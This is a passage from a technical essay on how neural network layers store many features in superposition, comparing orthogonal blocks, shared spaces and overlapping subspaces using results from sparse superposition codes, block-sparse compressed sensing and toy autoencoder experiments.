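If two features' directions overlap by 1/2, the smallest noise that can make one look like the other is half the active feature's value. For neighbours among 500 features spaced evenly around a circle, it is just 0.6%. Only noise and numerical precision, not geometry, therefore limit the size of an exclusive group in its own block.

Exclusive groups help even without walls. Suppose the features of 32 groups have random directions across all 4,096 dimensions, and the decoder compares readings only within each group. An absent feature now wins only if its noise exceeds the noise on the active feature by more than 1. The difference between two noise terms has twice the variance of one, but the margin has also doubled, from 1/2 to 1. The chance of an error falls from about exp(−d/8k) to about exp(−d/4k), which changes the limit to

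k < d/(4 ln m)

For a million features, that allows 74 active features instead of 37. Knowing that groups are exclusive therefore doubles k in a shared space, and making the blocks orthogonal then removes the remaining interference.

### The limit that noise sets

Sparse superposition codes, which engineers designed for noisy channels, use this arrangement. The sender has a dictionary of vectors divided into sections, picks one vector from each section and transmits their sum. The receiver has to work out which vectors the sender picked. The vectors are usually random, so the sections overlap, as exclusive groups in a shared space do.

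A channel can carry at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

bits per dimension, where P is the power of the signal in each dimension and σ² is the power of the noise. *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* (2010) proves that a practical decoder for these codes works at any rate below C, with an exponentially small chance of error.

If the noise in a layer is as strong as the signal, C is half a bit per dimension, so 4,096 dimensions carry 2,048 bits. Split among 32 groups, they give each group 64 bits, enough to choose among 2⁶⁴ features. If the noise has ten times the signal's power, each group gets 8.8 bits, enough for about 450 features. The theory describes very long codes, so a real layer would do somewhat worse. Even so, moderate noise leaves room for far more features than any network could have separate weights for.

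Making the blocks orthogonal doesn't change this limit, because each block has 1/B of the dimensions and 1/B of the signal, so the ratio of signal to noise is the same as in the undivided space. It does make decoding simpler, since choosing the largest reading within a block is the best possible method for features of equal strength in random noise. When sections overlap, the decoder in *Toward Fast Reliable Communication* has to work in steps, subtracting the vectors it can identify confidently before searching for the rest. This decoder approaches C only if the sender makes some sections stronger than others.

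The trade-off between k and ln m reappears here. *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability* (2012) notes that a code with a fixed number of sections needs sections of size 2^(dR/B), where R is the number of bits per dimension, written here with d for dimensions and B for sections. This has the same form as exp(d/(8B)). The threshold of 1/2 corresponds to a rate of 0.18 bits per dimension, and a better decoder raises the rate without changing the form. A code with few sections needs enormous dictionaries, while one with too many has so many active vectors that the receiver can't reliably recover them at rates up to C.

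### When the active features don't spread out

Everything so far assumes one active feature per block. If the data don't respect the blocks, the layout fails quickly.

Suppose 32 active features fall at random into 32 blocks. The chance that a given block stays empty is (31/32)³², or 36%. The rest follows from the same kind of count:

| Active features in a block | Share of blocks | Expected number of blocks |
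|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11.6 |
| One | 37% | 12.0 |
| Two or more | 26% | 8.5 |

On average, 12 of the 32 active features have a block to themselves, and the other 20 each share a block with at least one other active feature. The fullest block usually holds three or four. A winner-take-all decoder returns at most one feature per occupied block, so it loses an average of at least 11.6 of the 32. It also needs a threshold below which it reports nothing, or it would name a winner in every empty block.

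In crowded blocks, the winner will sometimes be an inactive feature. In the design with 500 features around a circle, suppose two features 72° apart are active, each with the value 1. Their sum has a length of 1.62 and points exactly along the feature halfway between them, so the decoder returns that feature with the value 1.62 and misses both active ones.

A threshold decoder also makes more errors when a second feature is active in a block, because the second feature doubles the variance of the noise there. With 8.9 million features in a block of 128 dimensions, this raises the expected number of false readings from 0.07 to several hundred. For the decoder to work with three active features, the block could hold only about 200 features. The whole layer would then hold about 6,600, compared with 8.9 million in a shared space with the same number of active features, 32. With four active features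 in a block, the rule allows fewer features than the block has dimensions, so superposition gains nothing.

The shared space avoids all this because its noise depends on the total number of active features, regardless of which groups they belong to. Fixed blocks reserve dimensions for each group, so when one group has no active features, its dimensions stay unused even if another group has many.

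Using more blocks than active features does not solve the problem. By the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, the layer would need more than 700 blocks for an even chance that 32 randomly placed features all land in different blocks. Each block would then have fewer than six dimensions.

This is a fair test of fixed blocks only if active features are spread at random. If at most one feature in each of the 32 groups is active at a time, as with the possible previous tokens, features within a group never collide. The block layout therefore helps only when the features in each group are mutually exclusive or close to it.

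### How many patterns the blocks rule out

With m features and k active, a shared space has C(m, k) possible patterns of activity, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Blocks with exactly one active feature each allow only (m/B)^B. For a million features, with k = B = 32:

| Rule | Possible patterns | Bits to name one pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Any 32 features | about 10¹⁵⁷ | 520 |
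| One from each of 32 blocks | about 10¹⁴⁴ | 478 |

Of all the patterns with 32 active features, only about one in five trillion has exactly one in each block. Measured in bits, though, the loss is only 8%, because identifying a feature among the 31,250 in its block takes nearly as many bits as identifying it among a million when the order of the 32 doesn't matter. The loss is a little over one bit per active feature and depends almost entirely on the number of blocks, B, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the blocks get larger. If blocks can be empty, m features give (1 + m/B)^B patterns, which in this example is only 0.1% more.

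*Sparse Regression Codes* (2019), a monograph on sparse superposition codes, compares the same two counts. The version without sections carries slightly more information, but the ratio between the two rates approaches 1 as the sections grow. The monograph uses sections despite the small loss because they make efficient decoders easier to design and analyse.

Research on associative memory found a similarly small loss of capacity. An associative memory stores patterns in the connections between neurons and recalls a pattern when it receives a cue. Its capacity is a property of the weights, so it isn't comparable with the number of features that fit in an activation vector, but the comparison between codes with and without blocks still applies. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) gives the classical capacity for patterns without blocks as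 up to ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per connection when each connection is either on or off. The best number of active neurons is log₂ N − 2 for N neurons, which is 10 for N = 4,096.

In a sparse block code, the neurons are divided into blocks and each pattern has one active neuron per block. According to *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020), memories that store such patterns have almost the same information capacity as those that store unrestricted sparse patterns, partly because recall can use the rule that each block has one active neuron. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (2015) analyses several models, with and without blocks, and finds that all of them can store on the order of N²/(log N)² patterns when about log N of the N neurons are active.

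So splitting the space into blocks loses little information, even though it severely restricts the permitted patterns. The danger is that some patterns that actually occur may not be permitted.

### Features that switch on together

Compressed sensing also uses the word "block", but for nearly the opposite structure. A block-sparse signal has only a few active blocks, and all the entries in an active block can be non-zero. The three coordinates of the helix described earlier would form one such block. *Variable Binding* warns against confusing block-sparse signals with block codes, in which every block has exactly one active entry.

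*Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) considers signals that are always a sum of vectors from a few subspaces out of a long list. It writes each subspace as a block of directions, so finding the right subspaces means finding the non-zero blocks. The subspaces don't have to be orthogonal. If they were, each could be read separately, without sparse recovery.

Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, work out how much a decoder gains from knowing the blocks. Let each group have s perpendicular directions, and let g groups be active, so that gs features are active in total. An ordinary sparse decoder, which ignores the groups, is certain to succeed if

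gs < (1/μ + 1)/2

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. A decoder that knows the groups is certain to succeed if

gs < (1/μ_B + s)/2

Here μ_B, the block coherence, is the largest overlap between any two groups. The overlap between two groups is the largest factor by which the matrix of inner products between their directions can stretch a vector, divided by s. Block coherence is never larger than μ, so if the directions within each group are perpendicular, the second condition allows at least as many active features as the first. If they aren't, a further term reduces the gain and can reverse it.

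The decoder is a version of matching pursuit. In each round, it chooses the whole group with the largest total response, then refits the values of all the groups chosen so far before subtracting. Under the second condition, it picks a correct group in every round and finishes after at most g rounds.

Eldar and colleagues construct a dictionary with the smallest possible block coherence from two sets of orthogonal directions. In 4,096 dimensions with groups of 16, it has 512 groups and 8,192 features. The block condition guarantees recovery of eight active groups, or 128 active features. For one choice of directions inside the groups, the ordinary condition guarantees recovery of only eight active features. This is the 16-fold gain that the paper emphasises, but that choice of directions is unusually bad for an ordinary decoder. Rotating the directions within their groups can reduce the largest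 overlap from 1/16 to 1/64 without changing μ_B. The ordinary condition then guarantees recovery of 32 active features, so the gain from knowing the groups is fourfold.

Such dictionaries are hard to find. Eldar and colleagues caution that dividing random directions into groups generally does not give satisfactory guarantees. In their simulations with random directions, though, the group decoder recovered signals significantly more often than the ordinary decoder, both with 400 directions in 40 dimensions (groups of four) and with 160 directions in 80 dimensions (groups of eight). The guarantees understate what usually happens because they cover every pattern.

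### Why groups save dimensions

*Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) treats structure more generally, as a list of the sets of features that may be active together. It uses a theorem by Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies that gives the number of random measurements needed to preserve the lengths of all the allowed signals. Each measurement corresponds to one dimension of activation space. Apart from constants, the number needed is the logarithm of the number of allowed sets plus the number of features active at once. The first term accounts for the measurements needed to identify which features are active, and the second for those needed to find their values.

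For G groups of s features with g groups active, this gives

d of order gs + g log(G/g)

while a decoder that ignores the groups needs

d of order gs log(G/g)

The search is now for active groups instead of active single features. Suppose a million features form 62,500 groups of 16, and eight groups are active. Ignoring constants, the formulas give about 200 dimensions when searching over groups and 1,150 when searching over single features.

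The same theorem shows why exclusive groups help a sparse optimiser so little. The logarithm of the number of allowed sets changes as follows in the two examples with a million features:

| Structure | Active features | Ignoring the structure | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight whole groups of 16 | 128 | 1,272 | 78 |
| One feature from each of 32 blocks | 32 | 360 | 331 |

If the 16 features in a block switch on together, finding one active feature identifies the other 15, whereas if only one can be active at a time, finding it just rules out the others in that block. Exclusivity helps a simple decoder by reducing interference. It helps sparse optimisation less, because fitting all the features together already removes most of that interference.

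Baraniuk and colleagues tested the group decoder on a signal of 4,096 entries with six active blocks of 64, or 384 non-zero values. It recovered the signal from 960 random measurements, while the ordinary version of the same algorithm returned spurious values and weakened the real ones. In repeated trials, the ordinary version needed about five measurements per non-zero value to match the group decoder. The group decoder also tolerates noise. After each round, its error is at most half the previous error plus a term proportional to the noise, under a condition that random measurements meet with high probability when there are enough of them.

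These savings assume that the decoder is given both the directions and the groups, but researchers have to estimate both for a trained network. Baraniuk and colleagues find that small departures from the assumed structure increase the error only slightly. If the signal doesn't follow the groups at all, the number of measurements needed returns to that of ordinary compressed sensing. Even with that many measurements, the decoder can only return a signal that fits its groups, so the part of the true signal that doesn't fit them remains as error.

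## What changes when subspaces overlap

If each group of features needs its own orthogonal subspace, the number of groups is limited, however many features each group holds. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d/r mutually orthogonal subspaces of r dimensions, so 4,096 dimensions can hold 256 groups of 16 dimensions each. A network of that width with 10,000 groups could not give each one an orthogonal subspace of that size. It could, however, store 10,000 whole subspaces in superposition by letting them overlap slightly, just as a shared space can store a million nearly perpendicular directions.

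### A union of subspaces

Suppose a layer stores G groups of features, each in its own r-dimensional subspace, and g groups are active on a given input. The activation vector h then lies in the space spanned by those g subspaces, which has gr dimensions. Each choice of active groups gives a different space, so the possible activation vectors form a union of subspaces. *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (2009) describes ordinary sparse signals in the same way, with one subspace for every choice of non-zero entries. With r = 16 and 20 of 10,000 groups active, the union contains about 4 × 10⁶¹ subspaces of 320 dimensions each. The decoder has to find which of these subspaces contains h and where h lies within it.

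Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, hypothesize that h in a language model is a sum of a few low-dimensional features, and that the subspaces of any two features are δ-orthogonal, meaning that no unit vector in one has an inner product larger than δ with a unit vector in the other. Each feature must also be irreducible: no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle of weekdays can meet this condition, but an exclusive group such as dog breeds does not. The hypothesis therefore treats the breeds as separate features with nearly perpendicular directions, whereas Huang and Hahn expect exclusive features to share a subspace.

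### Principal angles

Two r-dimensional subspaces form r angles, called principal angles, so two lines form just one. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each subsequent angle comes from the closest pair among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the subspaces are orthogonal, every principal angle is 90°. In the earlier game example, the tilted coin axis has only one dimension, so it forms a single principal angle with the plane of the throws. The cosine of that angle is 0.6, which makes it about 53°.

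To find the principal angles between two r-dimensional subspaces, one chooses r perpendicular unit vectors in each and forms the r × r matrix of inner products between the two sets. The cosines of the angles are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main axes. The largest cosine is the smallest δ for which the two subspaces are δ-orthogonal.

The table also gives the average overlap of two random subspaces. Each entry is the inner product of two random unit vectors, so its square averages 1/d. The r² squared entries add up to r²/d on average, and this sum equals the sum of the r squared cosines. The average squared cosine is therefore

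r/d

For random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 1/256, so a typical cosine is 1/16 and a typical angle is about 86°. The largest cosine for one random pair is usually about 0.12. A set of 10,000 random subspaces has about 50 million pairs, and a bell-curve estimate puts the largest cosine among all of them below 0.2. Placing the subspaces carefully would hardly reduce the average overlap, because the smallest possible average squared cosine for 10,000 of them is only 2.5% below the random value.

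Engels and colleagues prove that the number of δ-orthogonal subspaces can grow exponentially with d. They start from single directions with very small overlaps and bundle them r at a time. If no two directions overlap by more than ε, unit vectors from two different bundles overlap by at most rε/(1 − rε). This gives a number of subspaces of order

(1/r) exp(C d δ²/r²)

where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. Their upper bound has an exponent proportional to (d − r)δ² ln(1/δ), which barely changes as r grows, so the two bounds are exponentially far apart.

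The lower bound is too loose to show that 10,000 subspaces fit in the example. For δ = 0.2 and r = 16, the construction needs directions that overlap by at most 0.0104, below the 0.0156 typical of random directions. At most about 7,400 such directions can exist in 4,096 dimensions, enough for 460 subspaces. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which all 256 inner products between two bundles of 16 directions reinforce one another. In random subspaces they mostly cancel, and millions of subspaces would fit by the same bell-curve estimate.

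### Interference between active subspaces

To read one group, a decoder can project h onto the group's subspace, which keeps only the part of h that lies inside it. A unit vector in a random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions. It therefore puts r/d of its squared length into any given r-dimensional subspace. If each of the g active subspaces contributes a unit vector, the other g − 1 add squared interference of about

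(g − 1) r/d

to the reading. With 20 active subspaces of 16 dimensions, this is 19 × 16/4,096, or about 0.07, compared with 1 for the signal. The error has a length of about 0.27 in total and 0.07 along any single direction in the subspace.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the values in the subspace are. Suppose the subspace holds the seven days of the week, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Half the distance between neighbouring days is 0.43, over six times the typical error along that direction, so the decoder almost never picks the wrong day. For the 24 hours of a day, spaced the same way, half the distance is only 0.13, and the decoder picks the wrong hour about one time in 18.

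The number of stored subspaces, G, does not appear in this formula. It matters when the decoder also has to work out which subspaces are active, because with more subspaces there is a greater chance that an absent one picks up a lot of interference. The longest projection onto an absent subspace is at most about

√(g/d) × (√r + √(2 ln G))

The second term is the same one that limited the shared space, but applied to subspaces instead of single features. With 20 of 10,000 subspaces active, the formula gives 0.58, while the projection onto an active subspace has a length of about 1.04 ± 0.07. A threshold of 0.8 separates the two easily.

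Rao, Recht and Nowak (2012), in *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to Compressive Imaging*, analyse a stronger decoder. They compress a long list of values, divided into G groups of up to r values, into d random measurements. This turns the groups into random subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Their decoder considers all lists that would produce the observed h and chooses the one whose groups have the smallest total length. For any fixed list with g active groups, it recovers every value exactly, with high probability, if d is at least about

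g (√(2 ln(G − g)) + √r)² + gr

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the two formulas give:

| Subspaces stored | Longest absent projection, with 20 active | Active subspaces that the stronger decoder can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 48 |
| 1 million | 0.65 | 40 |
| 100 million | 0.70 | 34 |

Storing a million subspaces instead of 10,000 lowers the number that can be active at once from 48 to 40. With 10,000 stored, doubling the size of each subspace from 16 to 32 dimensions lowers it from 48 to 31. The number of dimensions in use at once is therefore a much tighter constraint than the number of subspaces stored. A space with only 256 subspaces, all orthogonal, can have all of them active at once.

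Another limit applies to every decoder. Eldar and colleagues note that g active groups have a unique representation only if no combination of values in any 2g groups, except all zeros, adds up to zero. Such a combination always exists when the 2g groups have more than d dimensions between them, so a decoder can recover every input only if 2gr ≤ d. In the example, this allows at most 128 active subspaces, provided that the layer stores at least twice as many as are active.

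As the angle between two subspaces shrinks, it becomes harder, and eventually impossible, for the decoder to distinguish which one is active. The general theorem of Rao and colleagues therefore includes a factor that grows without limit as the subspaces become parallel. A trained network might well place related groups at small angles, so the figures for random subspaces may be too optimistic for those groups.

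They are certainly too optimistic as guarantees for every pattern. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a condition equivalent to that of Eldar and colleagues for perpendicular directions:

g < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest principal cosine between any two subspaces. With μ just below 0.2, the condition guarantees recovery of only three active subspaces, compared with 48 for a typical pattern. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for single directions read through a ReLU. A guarantee for every pattern covers only of the order of √d active features, instead of d/log m, even when the directions overlap as evenly as possible.

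### Exclusive groups that share every dimension

Exclusive groups do not need subspaces of their own. Like the sections of a sparse superposition code, they can all share the whole space.

Take B exclusive groups of m/B features each, with random directions across all d dimensions. One feature per group is active with the value 1, so k = B. As in any shared space, an absent feature passes a threshold of 1/2 with a chance of roughly exp(−d/(8k)). The rule for orthogonal blocks allowed about one false reading per block. Allowing one per group here gives (m/B) exp(−d/(8k)) < 1, or

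d > 8k ln(m/B)

Orthogonal blocks have the same limit, since a reading is equally noisy in both layouts when k = B. Either layout can hold 32 groups of 8.9 million features in 4,096 dimensions.

The factor of 8 comes from the decoder. *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability for R < C* (Joseph and Barron, 2012) uses the decoder described earlier, which works in rounds and subtracts the vectors it has found before searching for the rest. The number of rounds is on the order of the logarithm of the section size. In one example, there are 65,536 sections of 65,536 vectors each, and the signal has seven times the power of the noise. At about half the channel's maximum rate, the theory predicts that the decoder finds the right vector in about 98.6% of the sections.

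When all active vectors are equally strong, this decoder works up to a rate of

½ P/(P + σ²)

nats per dimension, where P is the signal power, σ² is the noise power and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Without noise, the rate is 1/2. Choosing one feature from each of k groups takes k ln(m/B) nats, so the condition becomes d > 2k ln(m/B). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the fixed threshold allows 51 exclusive groups and the decoder that works in rounds allows 246. (The theory is for very long codes and tolerates mistakes in a small share of groups, so a real layer would fall somewhat short of this.)

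Joseph and Barron give the sections different amounts of power to approach the channel's maximum rate C. The strongest section has about 1 + P/σ² times the power of the weakest, which is eight times in the example.

An ideal decoder does not need sections of unequal strength. Barron and Joseph (2010), in *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, prove that a decoder can reach any rate below C with equally strong sections if it searches all allowed combinations for the one closest to the received vector. C grows without limit as noise disappears, so overlap sets no fixed maximum on the size of the groups. Orthogonal blocks also had no fixed maximum, but their decoder was much simpler. Searching all combinations is infeasible for a large dictionary, and Barron and Joseph did not know of a practical method that comes close to C with equal strengths.

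These results do not depend much on how the random vectors are drawn. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) proves that the errors are also exponentially rare when the vectors' entries are sums of coin flips instead of draws from a bell curve.

### What would tell the arrangements apart

Capacity alone therefore cannot show which arrangement a network uses. With a simple threshold decoder, groups that are never active together fit about equally well in separate subspaces or a shared space, and an ideal decoder removes most of the remaining difference. The better layout depends on which groups are active together, how noisy the layer is and what the next layer can compute. Since the next layer starts with a linear map, it reads features more like a fixed threshold does than like an exhaustive search.

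A network could also combine the layouts. A group that is active on every input, such as one that tracks position in the text, would interfere with reading any group whose subspace overlapped with its own, so it is a good candidate for an orthogonal block. Thousands of rarely active topics could share the remaining dimensions with little interference.

The arrangements make different predictions about directions and edits. Within a 16-dimensional subspace that holds many features, random directions typically overlap by 1/√16, or 0.25. Features from different overlapping subspaces typically overlap by only 1/√4,096, or 0.016, the same as in a shared space. An overlap that small is hard to distinguish from zero when the directions are estimates. High overlap within groups is good evidence against a fully shared space, but low overlap between groups is only weak evidence that the subspaces are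 orthogonal.

Adding up the groups' dimensions can settle that question only if there are enough groups. Two hundred random 16-dimensional subspaces almost certainly span 3,200 dimensions together, as 200 orthogonal blocks of the same size would. But the dimensions of orthogonal blocks can't add up to more than d, so a larger total shows that the groups are not all orthogonal.

Activity concentrated in one group is a more direct test of whether groups have small subspaces. If five features in the same 16-dimensional group are each active with value 1, each feature's reading picks up noise of about √(4/16), or 0.5, from the other four. In a shared space of 4,096 dimensions, the noise would be about 0.03, regardless of which groups the features belonged to.

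Subspace patching tests the same thing by measuring changes in the network's output. If a group has its own 16-dimensional subspace, replacing those 16 dimensions of h can change everything the group represents. In a shared space, 16 dimensions can contain at most 16 linearly independent feature directions, so a patch of that size would leave most of a large group in place. The table gives the predictions for d = 4,096 and r = 16, assuming random directions and groups with many more than 16 features.

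| Prediction | Shared space | Orthogonal blocks | Overlapping subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap within a group | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical overlap between groups | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Sum of the groups' dimensions | Groups have no small subspaces to add up | At most 4,096 | Can far exceed 4,096 |
| Noise when five features in one group are active | About 0.03 everywhere | About 0.5 in that group, none in others | About 0.5 in that group, 0.03 in others |
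| Effect of patching 16 dimensions | Changes a small part of a group and slightly alters all other features | Changes one whole group and nothing else | Changes one whole group and about 1/256 of the squared length of each other active group |

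## Small autoencoders trained on features known in advance

Testing these predictions requires a list of feature directions, and nobody has the true list for a language model. Researchers can instead invent the features. They generate sets of feature values with statistics they choose, train a small network to compress each set into fewer dimensions than there are features and then reconstruct it, and read the feature directions from the weights.

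Elhage and colleagues introduced the version that most later work copies in *Toy Models*. The network is an autoencoder, meaning that its target output is its own input. A d × m matrix W turns the m feature values into an activation vector h with d entries, so column i of W is the direction w_i. The readout measures h along the same directions, adds a learned bias b_i and applies a ReLU:

f̂_i = ReLU(⟨w_i, h⟩ + b_i)

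Training adjusts W and the biases to reduce the squared difference between f_i and f̂_i, summed over the features. In the basic data, each feature is active independently with probability p and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when active.

Rotating all the directions together changes none of the outputs, so the individual entries of W mean little. Experimenters therefore look at WᵀW, the m × m table of inner products between directions. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths, which are near 1 for stored features and near 0 for features the network has dropped. The other entries are the overlaps that cause interference.

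### Two features in one dimension

The case of two features and one dimension is small enough to work out by hand. The network can drop one feature, store the two in opposite directions, or store both in the same direction so that h is their sum. The best choice depends on how often they are active together. The table gives the average squared error when each feature is active on 10% of inputs, for simple weights that training could improve slightly.

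| Arrangement | Independent features | Never active together | Always active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Opposite directions | 0.003 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Same direction | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

An opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active. The smaller value then cancels part of the larger one, and the squared error averages 1/3. Independent features are both active on a share p² of inputs, so the mean squared error over all inputs is p²/3. Dropping one feature instead gives a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4, the variance of its value. For independent features, the opposite pair therefore has the lower error when p is below 4/7.

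If the features are never active together, the opposite pair makes no errors at any p, even if each feature is active half the time. If they are always active together, the opposite pair has an error of p/3, which is worse than dropping one feature, however rare they are. The best arrangement is then to represent both features with a single direction, which has an error of p/12, due entirely to differences between the two values.

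Trained networks behave much like this. Elhage and colleagues varied p and the importance of one feature relative to the other, and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, giving it the whole dimension and storing it in an opposite pair. In a larger test, with 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions, a network without the ReLU kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity. A network with the ReLU also kept only those five when features were dense, but stored more as features became sparser. At first, the extra features were stored in opposite pairs among the less important ones.

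### Orthogonal groups in data that has no groups

To see how features share dimensions in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues assign each one a fraction of a dimension,

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j ⟨ŵ_i, w_j⟩²

where ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. A feature with its own axis has D = 1. In the game example, rock has the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, so D = 2/3, and heads has 1 + 1, so D = 1/2. The five fractions add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

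They trained networks with 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions. One might expect the features to spread out evenly and D to change smoothly with sparsity. Instead, the values clustered at a few fractions:

| D | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Four features as a tetrahedron in three dimensions |
| 2/3 | Three features as a triangle in a plane |
| 1/2 | Two opposite features on a line |
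| 2/5 | Five features as a pentagon in a plane |
| 3/8 | Eight features as a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) in three dimensions |

Each shape occupies its own small subspace, orthogonal to the others. Geometers call such a combination a tegum product. The game example is the tegum product of a triangle and a line. If its five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have D = 3/5, but in the trained networks features had D = 2/3 or D = 1/2.

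These are orthogonal blocks, but the data contain no groups. All 400 features are independent and interchangeable, so nothing in the data determines which three share a triangle. Finding small orthogonal blocks in a network therefore doesn't show that the features inside them are related or mutually exclusive. Elhage and colleagues tentatively suggest that the blocks may form because they limit how many features can interfere with any one reading.

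They also suspect that such tidy shapes are partly specific to the toy model. The shapes in the table hold at most 2.7 features per dimension, whereas a million features in 4,096 dimensions would be 244 per dimension. The theory of random directions covers such crowding, but we can learn little about it from the catalogue of polygons.

### Features that come in sets

Real features are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, one random draw switches all the features on or off together, though their values still vary independently. They give the example of an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. An anticorrelated set is an exclusive group, meaning that at most one of its features is active at a time.

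Features from an exclusive group tended to share dimensions, preferably in opposite directions. For correlated features, the result depended on the room available:

1. With enough dimensions, they were perpendicular.
2. With fewer, they lay close together, so that each raised the other's reading instead of lowering it.
3. With fewer still, they merged. The network kept their principal component, the direction along which the pair varies most, and lost the difference between them.

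Three correlated pairs of features in a plane show the last two stages. When the features were sparse, they formed a hexagon, with the features in each pair side by side. As they became less sparse, the features in each pair moved closer until they merged.

In another experiment, two correlated sets of three features shared three dimensions. Training often arranged the six features as an octahedron, whose corners lie at the ends of three perpendicular axes. Each axis held one feature from each set, pointing in opposite directions. In the image example, fur might share an axis with windows. The features that share an axis are thus the ones that don't appear together. A researcher looking for a separate "animal" subspace would not find one, because the animal features and the building features each span all three dimensions.

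Similarly, in larger networks, all the features together were in superposition, but those in one correlated set were nearly perpendicular to one another. If this is also true of language models, the features active on a typical input could interfere with one another much less than the random-direction formula predicts.

### Two exclusive groups in twelve dimensions

Huang and Hahn used the same autoencoder to test whether exclusive groups receive separate subspaces. They divided 40 features into two groups of 20 and gave the network 12 dimensions. Each group independently had exactly one active feature with probability 0.75 and none otherwise, so both groups were active on 56% of inputs.

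After training, every overlap between the groups was zero, while features within a group overlapped. The outputs missed 0.059 of the variance in the feature values. Based on the singular values of the directions, each group occupied five dimensions, leaving two of the 12 unused. (Huang and Hahn's method for finding subspaces from activations alone, described later, must divide up all 12, so it returns two subspaces of six.) The network missed only 0.028 of the variance both when every group was always active and when each was inactive half the time. The error at the setting between these may have been higher because training settled on a poorer solution that left two dimensions unused.

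Huang and Hahn argue from this that mutual exclusivity could be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. The two-feature table supports their argument, since exclusive features can share a dimension without error even when each is active half the time. Features that always appear together never benefit from opposite directions, however rare they are. Sparsity helps independent features only because it makes them unlikely to be active at the same time.

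The same reasoning applies to groups. If each of the two groups of 20 features always has exactly one active feature, each feature is active on 5% of inputs. If the features were instead independent and equally frequent, two or more of a given set of 20 would be active on 26% of inputs. Confining the set to a small subspace increases reconstruction error because of this simultaneous activity.

The experiment shows that known exclusive groups can produce matching blocks. It doesn't separate the effect of exclusivity from that of sparsity, because every version has exclusive groups. A direct test would keep each feature's frequency fixed and draw the features independently. The closest substitute is Elhage and colleagues' experiment with 400 independent features, in which superposition and small blocks appeared without exclusive groups. So blocks can form without exclusivity, but exclusivity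 can determine which features share a block.

Huang and Hahn's other settings show when the blocks weaken:

- **Groups rarely active together.** When each group was inactive 75% of the time, both were active on only 6% of inputs, and small overlaps appeared between them. The network had little to gain from keeping them apart.
- **Too few dimensions.** With groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features in ten dimensions, the two groups of 15 shared dimensions with each other. Each of their features was active on 5% of inputs, against 15% in the small groups. The network missed 0.166 of the variance.
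- **Dimensions to spare.** With 16 dimensions for the same four groups, many features within a group also became perpendicular, and the missing variance fell to 0.016.

Groups of mutually exclusive features thus formed orthogonal blocks when the groups were often active together and there were enough dimensions for all of them. With fewer dimensions, the result was closer to overlapping subspaces. The orthogonal blocks also appeared in larger tests, with up to 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions.

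### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that interference between active features can contribute much of the reconstruction, whereas the work described above treats it as damage. The paper uses word statistics from real text instead of invented ones. Its data set divides Wikipedia articles into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and records which of 10,000 common words occur in each chunk. Each word is a feature with the value 0 or 1, and an autoencoder like the one above has to compress and rebuild each chunk's list of values.

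Words in a chunk predict one another, and the network can exploit this through the kind of overlap described earlier for "Christmas" and "December". Suppose it stores the two words along

w_C = (0.71, 0.5), w_D = (0.71, −0.5)

Each direction has a squared length of 0.75, and their inner product is 0.25. The reading for "Christmas" is then:

| Words present | Reading | After a bias of −0.25 and the ReLU |
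|---|---|---|
| "Christmas" and "December" | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.75 |
| "Christmas" alone | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "December" alone | 0.25 | 0 |

The higher reading in the usual context comes with a false reading when "December" appears alone and a weaker reading when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. The bias and ReLU remove the false reading.

In two dimensions, perpendicular directions of length 1 would rebuild both words exactly, but their squared lengths add up to 2, compared with 1.5 here. Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large squared weights, favours the smaller total. If the words always appeared together, one shared direction with a squared length of 1/2 for each word would be enough. "Christmas" and "December" would each contribute half of the reading for "Christmas", for a total of exactly 1.

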